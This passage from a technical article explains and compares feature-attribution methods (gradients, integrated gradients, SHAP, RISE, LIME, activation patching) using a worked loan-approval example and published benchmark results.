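| f = w − v | 0.52 | 1 |

The backward pass fills in the last column from the bottom up. Since f = w − v, the rate is 1 for w and −1 for v. u affects f through w, at a rate of 1, and through v, at a rate of −1 × g = −0.2, so its total rate is 0.8. Likewise, g has a rate of 1 through w and −1 × u = −0.4 through v, for a total of 0.6. The inputs a and b affect f only through u, so the rate is 0.8 × b = 0.64 for a and 0.8 × a = 0.4 for b. One backward pass has produced all three derivatives.

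For each input to an operation, the backward pass does about one multiplication and one addition, so an operation with two inputs becomes about five operations instead of one. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation* that five is the upper limit for programs built from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with 0 in many neural networks. They assume that every operation takes the same amount of computation. The limit does not depend on the program's number of inputs, and mathematicians call this the cheap gradient principle. In practice, reverse mode typically takes 5 to 10 times as long as running the program alone, according to *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022).

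*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, illustrates the saving with a program that multiplies many numbers. Multiplying 1,000 numbers takes 999 multiplications. Computing the 1,000 derivatives separately takes about 998,000, because each is the product of the other 999 numbers. Reverse mode computes the product and all its derivatives in at most 4,995 operations.

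Computing a gradient takes extra memory. The derivative for g above used the stored value of u, and a large network has to keep many such values until the backward pass reaches them. A program can save memory by storing only some of these values and recomputing the rest, but this takes longer.

Someone without the program can estimate the gradient by finite differences, raising each feature in turn by a small step, running the model again and dividing the change in output by the step. This takes n + 1 runs for n features. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, so the estimate takes 150,529 runs. At 100 runs a second, that is about 25 minutes. With access to the program, computing the gradient takes a tenth of a second if it requires as much computation as 10 runs.

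Finite differences are also less accurate. As Gasnikov and colleagues explain, a large step misses how the slope changes along the way, while a small step makes rounding errors matter more. If an interface rounds probabilities to four decimal places, a change of 0.00003 may disappear. Occlusion can be seen as a finite difference with a very large step, from the feature's original value to its replacement.

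Reverse mode needs the list of operations in the program, so an outsider cannot apply it to a model behind an interface. But a developer could run it for them and return the gradient without releasing the weights. Forward mode, the other standard method, also needs the program. It computes a rate of change alongside the values in a single run, which typically takes one to three times as much computation as an ordinary run. But each run covers only one direction of change, so the full gradient for n inputs takes n runs.

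A gradient can occasionally depend on how a programmer wrote the model. ReLU has a corner at 0, where its slope is undefined, and Bolte and colleagues follow the common convention of setting the slope there to 0. The computed gradient at x = 0 is then 0 for a program that computes x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and 1 for a program that returns x directly, although the two programs always give the same output. Inputs seldom fall exactly on a corner, so this matters less for explanations than the problems that arise when the gradient is correct.

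### When the gradient is zero

The simplest explanation based on a gradient is a saliency map, which shades each pixel of an image by the size of its derivative. The same idea fails for our loan applicant. The derivatives of the extended rule are

- 1 − ab for g,
- b(1 − g) for a, and
- a(1 − g) for b.

When g, a and b all equal 1, every derivative is zero, because the applicant qualifies through the guarantor alone and also through income and repayment record alone. The zeros correctly show that no small change in a single field matters, but as an attribution they give no credit to the fields that secured the approval. Occlusion gave the same zeros from 11 queries, so access to the formula has only reduced the computation needed to get the same unhelpful answer.

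Researchers call this saturation. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) illustrates it with a one-input function, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 6 the output is 0.9975 and the derivative is 0.0025. The input fully determines the output, but the curve is so flat there that the derivative makes the input look almost irrelevant.

Second derivatives would reveal more about the applicant. The second derivative with respect to g and a is −b, or −1 here, which shows that the effect of the guarantor depends on income. But even with reverse mode, second derivatives take more computation than the gradient. Gasnikov and colleagues estimate that computing them for every pair of features takes time proportional to n runs of the program, which for the colour photograph is again on the order of 150,000 runs.

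### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, avoids relying on the gradient at a single point. It starts from a reference input r that represents the absence of every feature and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The attribution for feature i is

(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at the point r + t(x − r)] dt.

The integral averages the derivative over the whole path, and the first factor multiplies this average by how far the feature moved. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(r).

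For the applicant, let r be 0 in every field. At a point t of the way along the path, g, a and b all equal t, so the derivative for g is 1 − t² and those for a and b are t(1 − t). The attributions are

- g: ∫₀¹ (1 − t²) dt = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3
- a, and likewise b: ∫₀¹ (t − t²) dt = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

The other seven fields have derivatives of zero throughout, so each gets an attribution of zero. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at several points. Ten evenly spaced points give 0.6675 for g, which is close enough for most purposes.

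These values equal the Shapley values by a theorem of the game theorist Guillermo Owen, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out. If each field switches from "no" to "yes" at its own random moment between 0 and 1, all orders are equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. When g switches at moment t, each other field has already switched with probability t. Switching g changes the output unless both a and b have already switched, so the probability of a change is 1 − t². This probability equals the derivative for g on the straight path, and averaging it over t gives the Shapley value.

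*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that the two methods agree when the formula is multilinear, meaning that no feature appears squared or inside a more complicated function. They also agree when the formula is a multilinear function plus a separate function of each feature. Neural networks rarely have this form.

Suppose a network computes g + ab² − gab² instead. It agrees with the lender's rule on all 1,024 applications, because squaring does not change 0 or 1. The Shapley values therefore stay the same, but integrated gradients now gives 0.75 to g, 0.08 to a and 0.17 to b. The record of no past default gets twice as much credit as high income, only because of how the network treats values between "yes" and "no". No applicant can submit such values, so a network trained on real applications would not have learned how to handle them.

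The attributions also depend on the path. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains that Shapley values average over every path that changes one feature at a time. Integrated gradients uses the straight path. For the lender's original formula, a path that raises g from 0 to 1 before the other fields gives g all the credit, while one that raises a, then b, then g gives it all to b. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several proposed alternatives to the straight path for images, including one that moves through progressively blurred copies and another that favours points with low gradients.

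### Baselines and text

The reference input, or baseline, is the same kind of choice as the replacement value in black-box methods. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − rᵢ, a baseline of "high" for income gives income no credit, just as that replacement did in the Shapley calculation. Full access to the model does not determine which baseline is right.

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), changing the baseline nearly doubled the score of integrated gradients on 500 photographs, with no change to the classifier. On a measure that combines the insertion and deletion tests, integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's own method, which follows a different path, ranged only from 0.314 to 0.345.

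One remedy is to average the attributions over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes one such method, expected gradients, which usually draws the baselines from the data and so depends less on any single one. This changes the question to how the input differs from a typical case, as does filling in absent fields from random applicants. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes clear what the input is being compared with. It also warns that the average state of a physical system may never occur, and that a model may respond to it unexpectedly.

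Text is more difficult because a word can't be changed slightly. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient describes how small changes to those numbers affect the output. Points on a straight path between two tokens' lists usually don't correspond to any token, so the model may never have processed anything like them in training. Using zeros as the baseline is also a problem, because in Hase and colleagues' experiment, zeroing tokens left a model much less accurate than replacing them with placeholders did.

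The explainer also has to combine a token's attributions into one score. If two of the token's numbers have attributions of 0.3 and −0.3, their sum is 0 and their Euclidean length is 0.42. The sum gives the net effect, while the length measures how strong the effects are regardless of sign. Exact derivatives may be less of an advantage for words, since occlusion beat the gradient-based methods in Fel and colleagues' test on film reviews.

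An explainer can avoid the problem by varying the probability that a word is present instead of the word itself. The average output then changes smoothly with each probability, and Owen's theorem gives each word's Shapley value. This needs only queries, because the derivative with respect to a word's probability is the average difference between outputs with and without that word.

### Checking that a map depends on the model

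A saliency map that traces an object's edges can look convincing even if it does not depend on the classifier, since an edge detector would produce a similar image. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or cumulatively across layers. The second trains the network on data with shuffled labels. The map should change substantially in both cases. If it does not, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

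Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods that alter the backward pass to produce sharper pictures, failed the first check. Plain gradients do not share this fault. When *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared maps from trained and fully randomised image classifiers, the plain gradient maps were among those that changed most. The paper adds that sensitivity to the weights does not make a method faithful. In the loan applicant's case, replacing the lender's formula with a random one would almost certainly change the three zeros, so the gradient would pass the check even though the zeros explain nothing.

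Results for other methods vary with the network and the layers tested. SmoothGrad reduces noise in a map by averaging the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested it on 40 apple images with a classifier of crop diseases. SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the final layer was randomized, and 0.81 after the last block of feature-detecting layers was randomized too. The correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were also randomized. But in *Playing the network backward*, SmoothGrad was one of the methods that changed most on an image transformer, a different type of network.

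Integrated gradients has a similarly mixed record. Its poor results on images may arise because it multiplies the average gradient by the input's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a bright object can remain visible in the map even when the gradients are random. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) notes that earlier work rated the method poorly on randomisation tests, but finds that it does fairly well on a weather-forecasting network.

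Black-box maps can also change little when the model is randomised. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a classifier of medical images and compared the maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. Integrated gradients changed most, with a similarity of 0.628, while RISE stayed close to 1. But RISE's ranking of image regions did change, including which regions ranked highest. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for maps in which every region gets a positive score. For example, RISE's scores for the loan application have a cosine similarity of 0.986 with an uninformative map that gives every field the same score.

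The choice of which layers to randomise can also affect the test's result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites published criticism of randomising a network from the top layer down, and uses the test only alongside other evidence. Another kind of check tests whether the explanation stays the same when the outputs do. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes work by Kindermans and colleagues, who added a constant to a network's inputs while keeping its output the same. Some saliency methods still produced different maps, much as the attribution for gender changed when "male" was coded as 1 instead of 0.

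### Estimating gradients from queries

Finite differences change one pixel at a time. Cai and Wunder propose GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation), which adds random noise to all the pixels at once. If brightening pixel i raises the classifier's score, noisy copies in which that pixel is brighter will tend to score higher. The method multiplies each output by the noise added to pixel i and averages the results:

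∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (1/N) × Σ f(x + ε) × εᵢ/σ².

Here N is the number of queries, and ε contains one random amount per pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The formula estimates the average gradient over the noisy copies, which approaches the gradient at x as σ shrinks.

The raw gradient would suffer from saturation, so GEEX estimates integrated gradients instead. Rather than making many queries at each of a few points on the path, it gives every query its own random position α between the baseline r and the image x:

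attribution of pixel i ≈ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × (1/N) × Σ f(r + α(x − r) + ε) × εᵢ/σ².

Nearby points on the path have similar gradients, so a query at one point also improves the gradient estimates for its neighbours. The method adds each set of random amounts once and subtracts it once, which cancels the part of the output that does not depend on those amounts.

Cai and Wunder tested GEEX with 5,000 queries per explanation on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and ordinary photographs (ImageNet). Their version of the deletion test measures the average share of its confidence the classifier loses as the most important pixels are deleted, so a higher score is better. For the first three columns of results, they replaced deleted pixels with the baseline, which was black for the two simpler datasets and a blurred copy for the photographs. For the last column, they used random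 values.

| Method | Access | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet | ImageNet, random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.9434 | 0.9275 | 0.8805 | 0.9155 |
| SmoothGrad | White-box | 0.8838 | 0.8399 | 0.3781 | 0.8557 |
| GEEX | Queries | 0.9466 | 0.9350 | 0.7952 | 0.9058 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.9101 | 0.8931 | 0.7659 | 0.8699 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.8653 | 0.8167 | 0.6928 | 0.8837 |
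| Random order | None | 0.3085 | 0.3567 | 0.4003 | 0.7434 |

On the two simpler datasets, GEEX did slightly better than integrated gradients. Cai and Wunder attribute this to GEEX using more points along the path, although integrated gradients has an exact gradient at each of its points. If a gradient takes as much computing as 5 to 10 runs of the model, 5,000 queries take as much as 500 to 1,000 exact gradients. The result shows that queries can match a standard white-box method on small images, but the comparison did not give the two methods equal computing.

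On photographs with the blurred baseline, integrated gradients led by 0.085. With random replacement values, its lead shrank to 0.010. Some of that reduction comes from the test itself, because random values destroy so much of the image that even a random order scores 0.7434. GEEX's improvement over a random order was 82 per cent of that of integrated gradients with the blurred baseline and 94 per cent with random values. SmoothGrad did worse than a random order with the blurred baseline but much better than one with random values. Picard and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion are all optimal when deletion means setting pixels to zero, so this version of the test could not separate white-box methods from black-box ones on such a model.

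The size of the images explains why GEEX falls behind. Consider a model that multiplies each of n pixels by the same weight c and adds up the results. One pair of queries, with the noise added and then subtracted, estimates the derivative for pixel i as

c × εᵢ²/σ² + c × Σ εᵢεⱼ/σ²,

where the sum covers all the other pixels. The first term averages to c, the right answer. Each other pixel contributes a term that averages to zero but has a standard deviation of c. The typical error from one pair is therefore about √n times the answer, and averaging over M pairs reduces it to about √(n/M) times.

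An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 2,500 pairs leave an error of about 56 per cent of the answer. The ImageNet classifier takes 268,203 numbers as input, and the same 2,500 pairs leave an error about 10 times the size of the answer. Reducing that error to the MNIST level would take about 1.7 million queries. Finite differences would give the exact answer for this simple model after 268,204 queries, so random noise is useful mainly when a rough estimate is enough. In a real classifier some pixels matter far more than others, which changes these figures. Cai and Wunder find that GEEX's score on photographs approaches that of integrated gradients as the number of queries grows.

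For photographs, Cai and Wunder also reduce the error by blurring the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together. This makes patterns that span several pixels easier to detect. But the estimator assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent, and they acknowledge that blurring gives up some correctness to make the explanation more useful. Blurring groups features to save queries, as superpixels do, but the groups have no fixed boundaries. Cai, Ardoin and Wunder's later *GEFA* (2025) extends query-based gradient estimation to a general framework for feature attribution.

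A good deletion score does not require an accurate gradient. In *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared a similar estimator's results on photographs with exact gradients. The cosine similarity was only 0.114 after 10,000 noisy copies and 0.205 after 100,000. Adding noise only to random blocks a tenth of the image's size raised it to 0.385.

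Yet maps made from estimated gradients scored better than maps made from exact ones in every comparison, across four gradient-based methods and four classifiers. For integrated gradients on one classifier, the deletion score improved from 11.9 to 10.3 (lower is better) and the insertion score from 62.2 to 64.8 (higher is better). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added noise smooths out erratic detail in the exact gradient. If so, part of the black-box method's advantage comes from estimating a smoother quantity, which a white-box explainer could also compute by averaging exact gradients over noisy copies of the input. SmoothGrad does this at a single point, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests it improved on the plain gradient for all four classifiers.

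## Faithfulness compared on image and security classifiers

A gradient takes far less computing than thousands of queries, but attributions built from it are not necessarily more faithful. In experiments that put both kinds of method through the same tests, black-box methods have tended to score best on image classifiers, and white-box methods have tended to score best on security classifiers.

### Image classifiers

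*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 attribution methods on three image classifiers. ResNet50V2 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT is a transformer that cuts the image into patches and passes information between them through attention. The faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, averaged over 1,280 photographs, and higher is better.

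The table gives the results for eight of the methods. VarGrad works like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the noisy copies' gradients instead of the average. HSIC measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the output. The filtered columns show results with a correction that Muzellec and colleagues propose for white-box methods.

| Method | Access | ResNet50V2 | ResNet50V2, filtered | ViT | ViT, filtered | Seconds per 100 images (ResNet50V2, unfiltered) |
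|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | White-box | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 43 |
| SmoothGrad | White-box | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 47 |
| VarGrad | White-box | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 42 |
| Occlusion | Queries | 0.20 | – | 0.09 | – | 368 |
| HSIC | Queries | 0.33 | – | 0.20 | – | 456 |
| Sobol indices | Queries | 0.34 | – | 0.14 | – | 578 |
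| RISE | Queries | 0.41 | – | 0.18 | – | 626 |

On ResNet50V2, RISE scored highest but took about 15 times as long as integrated gradients and 800 times as long as the plain gradient. Before filtering, a black-box method came first on all three classifiers, but black-box methods as a group did not lead. VarGrad beat every black-box method except RISE on ResNet50V2, and occlusion did worse than integrated gradients on both classifiers in the table.

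Muzellec and colleagues attribute the low scores of many gradient methods to fine-grained noise. A Fourier transform splits a map into patterns from coarse to fine, and the white-box maps contained more of the fine ones. Much of this noise comes from max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest number in each small block. In the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to the position of that number and the other positions get zero, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Striding, in which a layer skips positions to shrink the image, adds to the pattern. An untrained ResNet50 also had the pattern, and replacing max-pooling with averaging weakened it, so the pattern comes from the network's design rather than its training.

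The zeros are correct, because slightly changing a number that is not the largest in its block has no effect on the output. But the faithfulness score measures the effect of removing whole pixels, often together with their neighbours, and the effect of a tiny change predicts that poorly.

The correction, FORGrad, removes from the gradient all patterns finer than a cut-off before computing the attribution, which takes almost no extra time. On ResNet50V2, it closed about three quarters of the gap between SmoothGrad and RISE, and the filtered SmoothGrad took a thirteenth of RISE's time. The effect was smaller on ViT, which has no max-pooling. On ConvNeXt, the plain gradient's score rose from −0.01 to 0.06, but that of integrated gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. RISE scored 0.13. FORGrad has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses its cut-off by maximising the same faithfulness score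 on a separate set of photographs.

### Newer comparisons on transformers

Results from one network may not hold for another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on a convolutional network and seven transformers, using 1,000 photographs. They ranked the methods by the pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if its highest-rated pixel lies inside a box around the object. The average correlation between the rankings on different networks was only 0.35. The correlation between the convolutional network and one of the most recent transformer designs was 0.17.

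Access to internals made no consistent difference in the pointing game. Averaged over the eight networks, the methods that use gradients scored 0.87 (SmoothGrad), 0.77 (integrated gradients) and 0.71 (the plain gradient), while those that use only inputs and outputs scored 0.87 (LIME), 0.84 (occlusion) and 0.78 (RISE). But a random pixel scores 0.61, and the pointing game does not measure faithfulness, since a classifier may rely on something outside the object's bounding box.

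Nishankar and colleagues also used faithfulness correlation, which tests whether replacing random sets of pixels lowers the output most when those pixels have high attributions. The methods scored almost the same, possibly because each set held only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, too few to change most outputs much. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this setting. *HiLRP* (2026) found that the measure had the same weakness on transformers and measured agreement with Shapley values instead.

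Other recent deletion tests on transformers leave out black-box methods such as RISE and LIME. *DAVE* (2026) compares its method only with gradient-based and transformer-specific ones. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes the 196 patches of an image one by one, and its four methods, which all read the network's internals, score between 0.27 and 0.38. In the ViT test by Muzellec and colleagues, white-box methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.19 before filtering and black-box methods from 0.09 to 0.20, so the choice of method mattered far more than access to internals.

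### Security software

White-box methods did better in an earlier study of security classifiers. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues explained the decisions of four small neural networks that detect malware or faulty code. The white-box methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network while keeping its total the same in every layer. The black-box methods were LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, which fits a mixture of linear models.

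The table shows the area under the curve from a deletion test on each network for three of the methods. Lower values are better.

| What the network examines | Features per input | LIME | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 50 | 0.571 | 0.856 | 0.574 |
| PDF files | 135 | 0.257 | 0.213 | 0.206 |
| Properties of Android apps | Thousands | 0.580 | 0.472 | 0.446 |
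| Bytecode of Android apps | Up to 520,000 | 0.919 | 0.858 | 0.499 |

LIME used 500 altered copies of each input, however many features the input had. It matched integrated gradients on 50 features and fell further behind as the number of features grew. We would expect this pattern from the argument about search cost, because a fixed number of queries covers a smaller share of the possibilities as features are added. But four systems are weak evidence for a trend, especially since they also use different types of network.

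Warnecke and colleagues conclude that white-box methods rank better on all six of their criteria, but their figures are less one-sided. Averaged over the four systems, LIME scored 0.582 on the deletion test, where lower is better. That is slightly better than the plain gradient (0.600) but well behind integrated gradients (0.431) and LRP (0.454). All six methods got the lowest rating for robustness because published attacks can manipulate their explanations. LIME took 0.21 seconds on average, against 0.30 for integrated gradients, but its time excludes creating the altered copies and querying the model on them.

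White-box methods had their clearest lead in stability, the overlap between the top features in repeated runs, because their results were identical every time. For LIME the overlap was about 45 per cent on source code and 4 per cent on bytecode, where only two of the top 50 features would recur in a typical pair of runs. Stability does not establish faithfulness, because a method can give the same unhelpful answer in every run.

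Black-box methods sometimes produced no usable explanation. They learn from altered copies of an input that change the classifier's verdict, but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues found that it could be enough for 5 per cent of the copies to change the verdict, but only 31 per cent of the harmless apps in one collection reached that share.

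They also tried to work around the lack of access by training new networks to imitate two of the originals from their predictions, then applying LRP to the copies. The top ten features overlapped with those from the original network by about 70 per cent for Android apps and 55 per cent for PDF files. Someone who can make enough queries may therefore recover part of what a white-box method would find, although the resulting explanations describe the copy rather than the original.

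Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, applied similar criteria to neural networks that detect intrusions. They call white-box methods slightly superior because, in their summary, these methods lead on two of the six criteria and black-box methods lead on one. The other three, including the removal of top features, are ties. The black-box results come from their earlier study, which covered seven types of model instead of one, so some of the differences may come from the models.

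Their removal test also retrains the network without the top features. This measures whether the task needs those features rather than whether the original network used them, because a retrained network can switch to others that carry the same information. On one dataset, accuracy stayed level or rose as the features LRP ranked highest were removed.

### What a deletion test rewards

Insertion and deletion curves are still the standard benchmarks for attributions, according to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025). These curves may favour black-box methods, because RISE, LIME and occlusion remove parts of the input and record the effect, and the curves are computed in the same way. Muzellec and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible reason for the black-box lead, since a gradient comes from a network trained to classify images, not to predict the effect of removing pixels.

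One form of this objection is that the explainer and the test use the same replacement value. If that fully explained the black-box methods' lead, changing the value in the test should shrink it. Muzellec and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with random noise instead of zeros, and the lead grew. Among the black-box methods, RISE fell from 0.41 to 0.34 and HSIC rose from 0.33 to 0.36. Among the gradient methods, VarGrad fell from 0.36 to 0.16 and integrated gradients from 0.24 to 0.06. Filtered SmoothGrad also fell, from 0.37 to 0.21, so filtering did not make up the difference. The security results also count against a simple version of the objection, because integrated gradients did better than LIME on PDF files even though LIME and the deletion test both set removed features to zero.

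With both kinds of method, a noisy map can also get a good deletion score without identifying the pixels that matter, because scattered holes seem to disrupt the classifier wherever they fall. Muzellec and colleagues scored random maps as a control. Deleting scattered random pixels gave a deletion score of 0.138, hardly worse than the plain gradient's 0.127, while a random map in the form of a single blob scored 0.205. The insertion score separated the plain gradient (0.316) from the scattered pixels (0.179) much better.

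Even when the two scores are combined, a method can score well though its maps depend little on the trained weights. Guided backpropagation failed the check for this dependence but scored 0.31 on ResNet50V2, well above the plain gradient, which passed. A sharp outline of the object may identify good pixels to delete even if the classifier had little influence on the outline.

### Searching for the highest score

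If a score measures how good an explanation is, an explainer could search for the explanation with the highest score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this for a language model that classifies film reviews by sentiment. Their score takes the average drop in the model's output as words are removed in order of claimed importance. It then subtracts the average amount by which the output stays below its original value as the words are added to an empty text in the same order.

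Only the order of the words affects this score. A review of average length has 19 words and so about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible orders, too many to try. Zhou and Shah use a beam search:

1. Try every word in first place and keep the B choices with the best partial scores.
2. Extend each of these with every remaining word, and again keep the best B.
3. Repeat until every word has a place.

With B = 1, a 19-word review has 190 partial orders to test. Each takes two queries, one with the chosen words missing and one with only those words present, for a total of 380.

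| Method | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Beam search, B = 100 | 0.720 |
| Beam search, B = 1 | 0.697 |
| LIME | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 |
| Plain gradient | 0.218 |
| Random order | 0.006 |

The search with B = 1 took 0.38 seconds per review, compared with 4.75 for LIME. Two other scores require no search, because Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion is optimal for them. One measures whether removing the top word changes the decision, and the other compares the ranking with the effect of removing each word separately.

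The score depends only on the model's outputs, so a complete search by queries would reach the highest possible value, and no method that reads the weights could exceed it. On such a test, access to internals can only help an explainer find a good order sooner. A win for a black-box method is therefore not evidence that studying the internals would reveal nothing more about how the model works.

The highest score also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. On the loan application, with "no" as the replacement value, two orders reach the maximum score of 8/11. One is g, a, b, then the seven irrelevant fields. The other is g, a, the seven irrelevant fields, then b. They tie because the model refuses once g and a are removed, so removing b later makes no difference. A search could return either order, but the second ranks b below fields the model ignores, even though b matters exactly as much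 as a.

Zhou and Shah tested whether their search had merely exploited the score. They gave reviews random labels, inserted text that revealed the label, and retrained the model, which then had to rely on the inserted text to be accurate. When this text was a single word, the search, LIME and occlusion all found it every time. When they inserted a sentence into reviews with one of the two labels, 92 per cent of the words the search ranked highest came from that sentence, compared with 84 per cent for LIME. But when reviews with either label received a sentence, the search's share was only 67 per cent, behind LIME at 72 and the plain gradient at 70. Deleting a sentence that signals one label doesn't produce a review with the other, so a deletion-based score gave the search little guidance. The plain gradient did better here than its score of 0.218 suggests.

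### An impossibility result for SHAP and integrated gradients

SHAP and integrated gradients need different access to the model, but both are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the total change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method with both properties can be guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting how the output responds to changes near the input.

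To see why, suppose a lender's approval score depends only on income, the applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is an income of zero. Models A and B both give a score of 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at £30,000, so completeness gives income an attribution of 0.5 in both. In model A the score rises steadily with income. In model B it peaks at 0.6 at £20,000 and then falls. Earning slightly more would therefore raise the applicant's score in A and lower it in B, but she cannot tell from the attribution which model she faces. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, one feature at a time.

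The general theorem covers any attempt to infer a model's local behaviour from the attribution alone. For example, a user may want to know whether the output rises or falls with a feature. The worst-case probability of a correct answer among rising models plus the worst-case probability among falling models is at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over a range around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Second, the possible models include piecewise linear functions that match any local behaviour of interest and change slope freely elsewhere. ReLU networks can represent such functions. The theorem does not cover yes/no fields like our original lender's. It also does not cover models known to be linear, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

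The result is also a worst-case one, showing that misleading models exist but not that training tends to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average over a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For the baselines they consider, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign in 25 to 50 per cent of these models.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and asked two practical questions: whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, although the questions concerned single pixels while SHAP had to work with groups of pixels.

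This result applies to integrated gradients even though the method uses the model's internals, because summing the gradients along the path loses the information. The gradient at the input would distinguish model A from model B, and so would two queries at slightly different incomes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient at the input always detects sensitivity to small enough changes.

For larger changes, they recommend asking a precise question and querying the model until the answer is clear. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the output never changes faster than L times the feature. With n random queries, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

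1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and the test never raises a false alarm. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92 per cent chance. If ten features can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a chance above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee also requires knowing L, which, like monotonicity, queries cannot establish. An explainer with the weights can calculate an upper limit, though often a loose one.

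## What activations add and the choices they require

An explainer who can read and overwrite activations can test which part of a network carries a piece of information, and how the output changes when only that part is changed. An explainer limited to queries can't do either, because changing the input also changes everything the network computes from it.

For example, suppose the two lenders' programs that always give the same outputs are both networks. The first computes an activation u, which is 1 if income is high and there is no past default, and approves if g or u is 1. The second looks up a stored answer and has no activation equivalent to u. If the explainer sets u to 1 while the first network processes an application it would otherwise refuse, it approves the application.

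### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a model that completes sentences about landmarks.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. The correct answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome", and record the output.
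3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored in the first.

If "Paris" becomes more likely in the third run, the component carries information that affects the answer. A component can be as large as a layer or as small as a neuron. Many studies patch attention heads, the units that pass information between words.

A common measure is the logit difference D, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome":

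effect = (D in run 3 − D in run 2) / (D in run 1 − D in run 2).

If D is 4 in the first run, −4 in the second and −2 in the third, the effect is 2/8, so the component restores a quarter of the difference.

The direction of copying also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from the original run into the altered one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If a second applicant has "no" in every field, copying u = 1 from our loan applicant's run into theirs produces an approval, so u is sufficient. Copying u = 0 the other way changes nothing, because our applicant still has a guarantor, so u isn't necessary. An explainer who ran only the second test would conclude that u doesn't matter, much as occlusion gave every field a score of zero.

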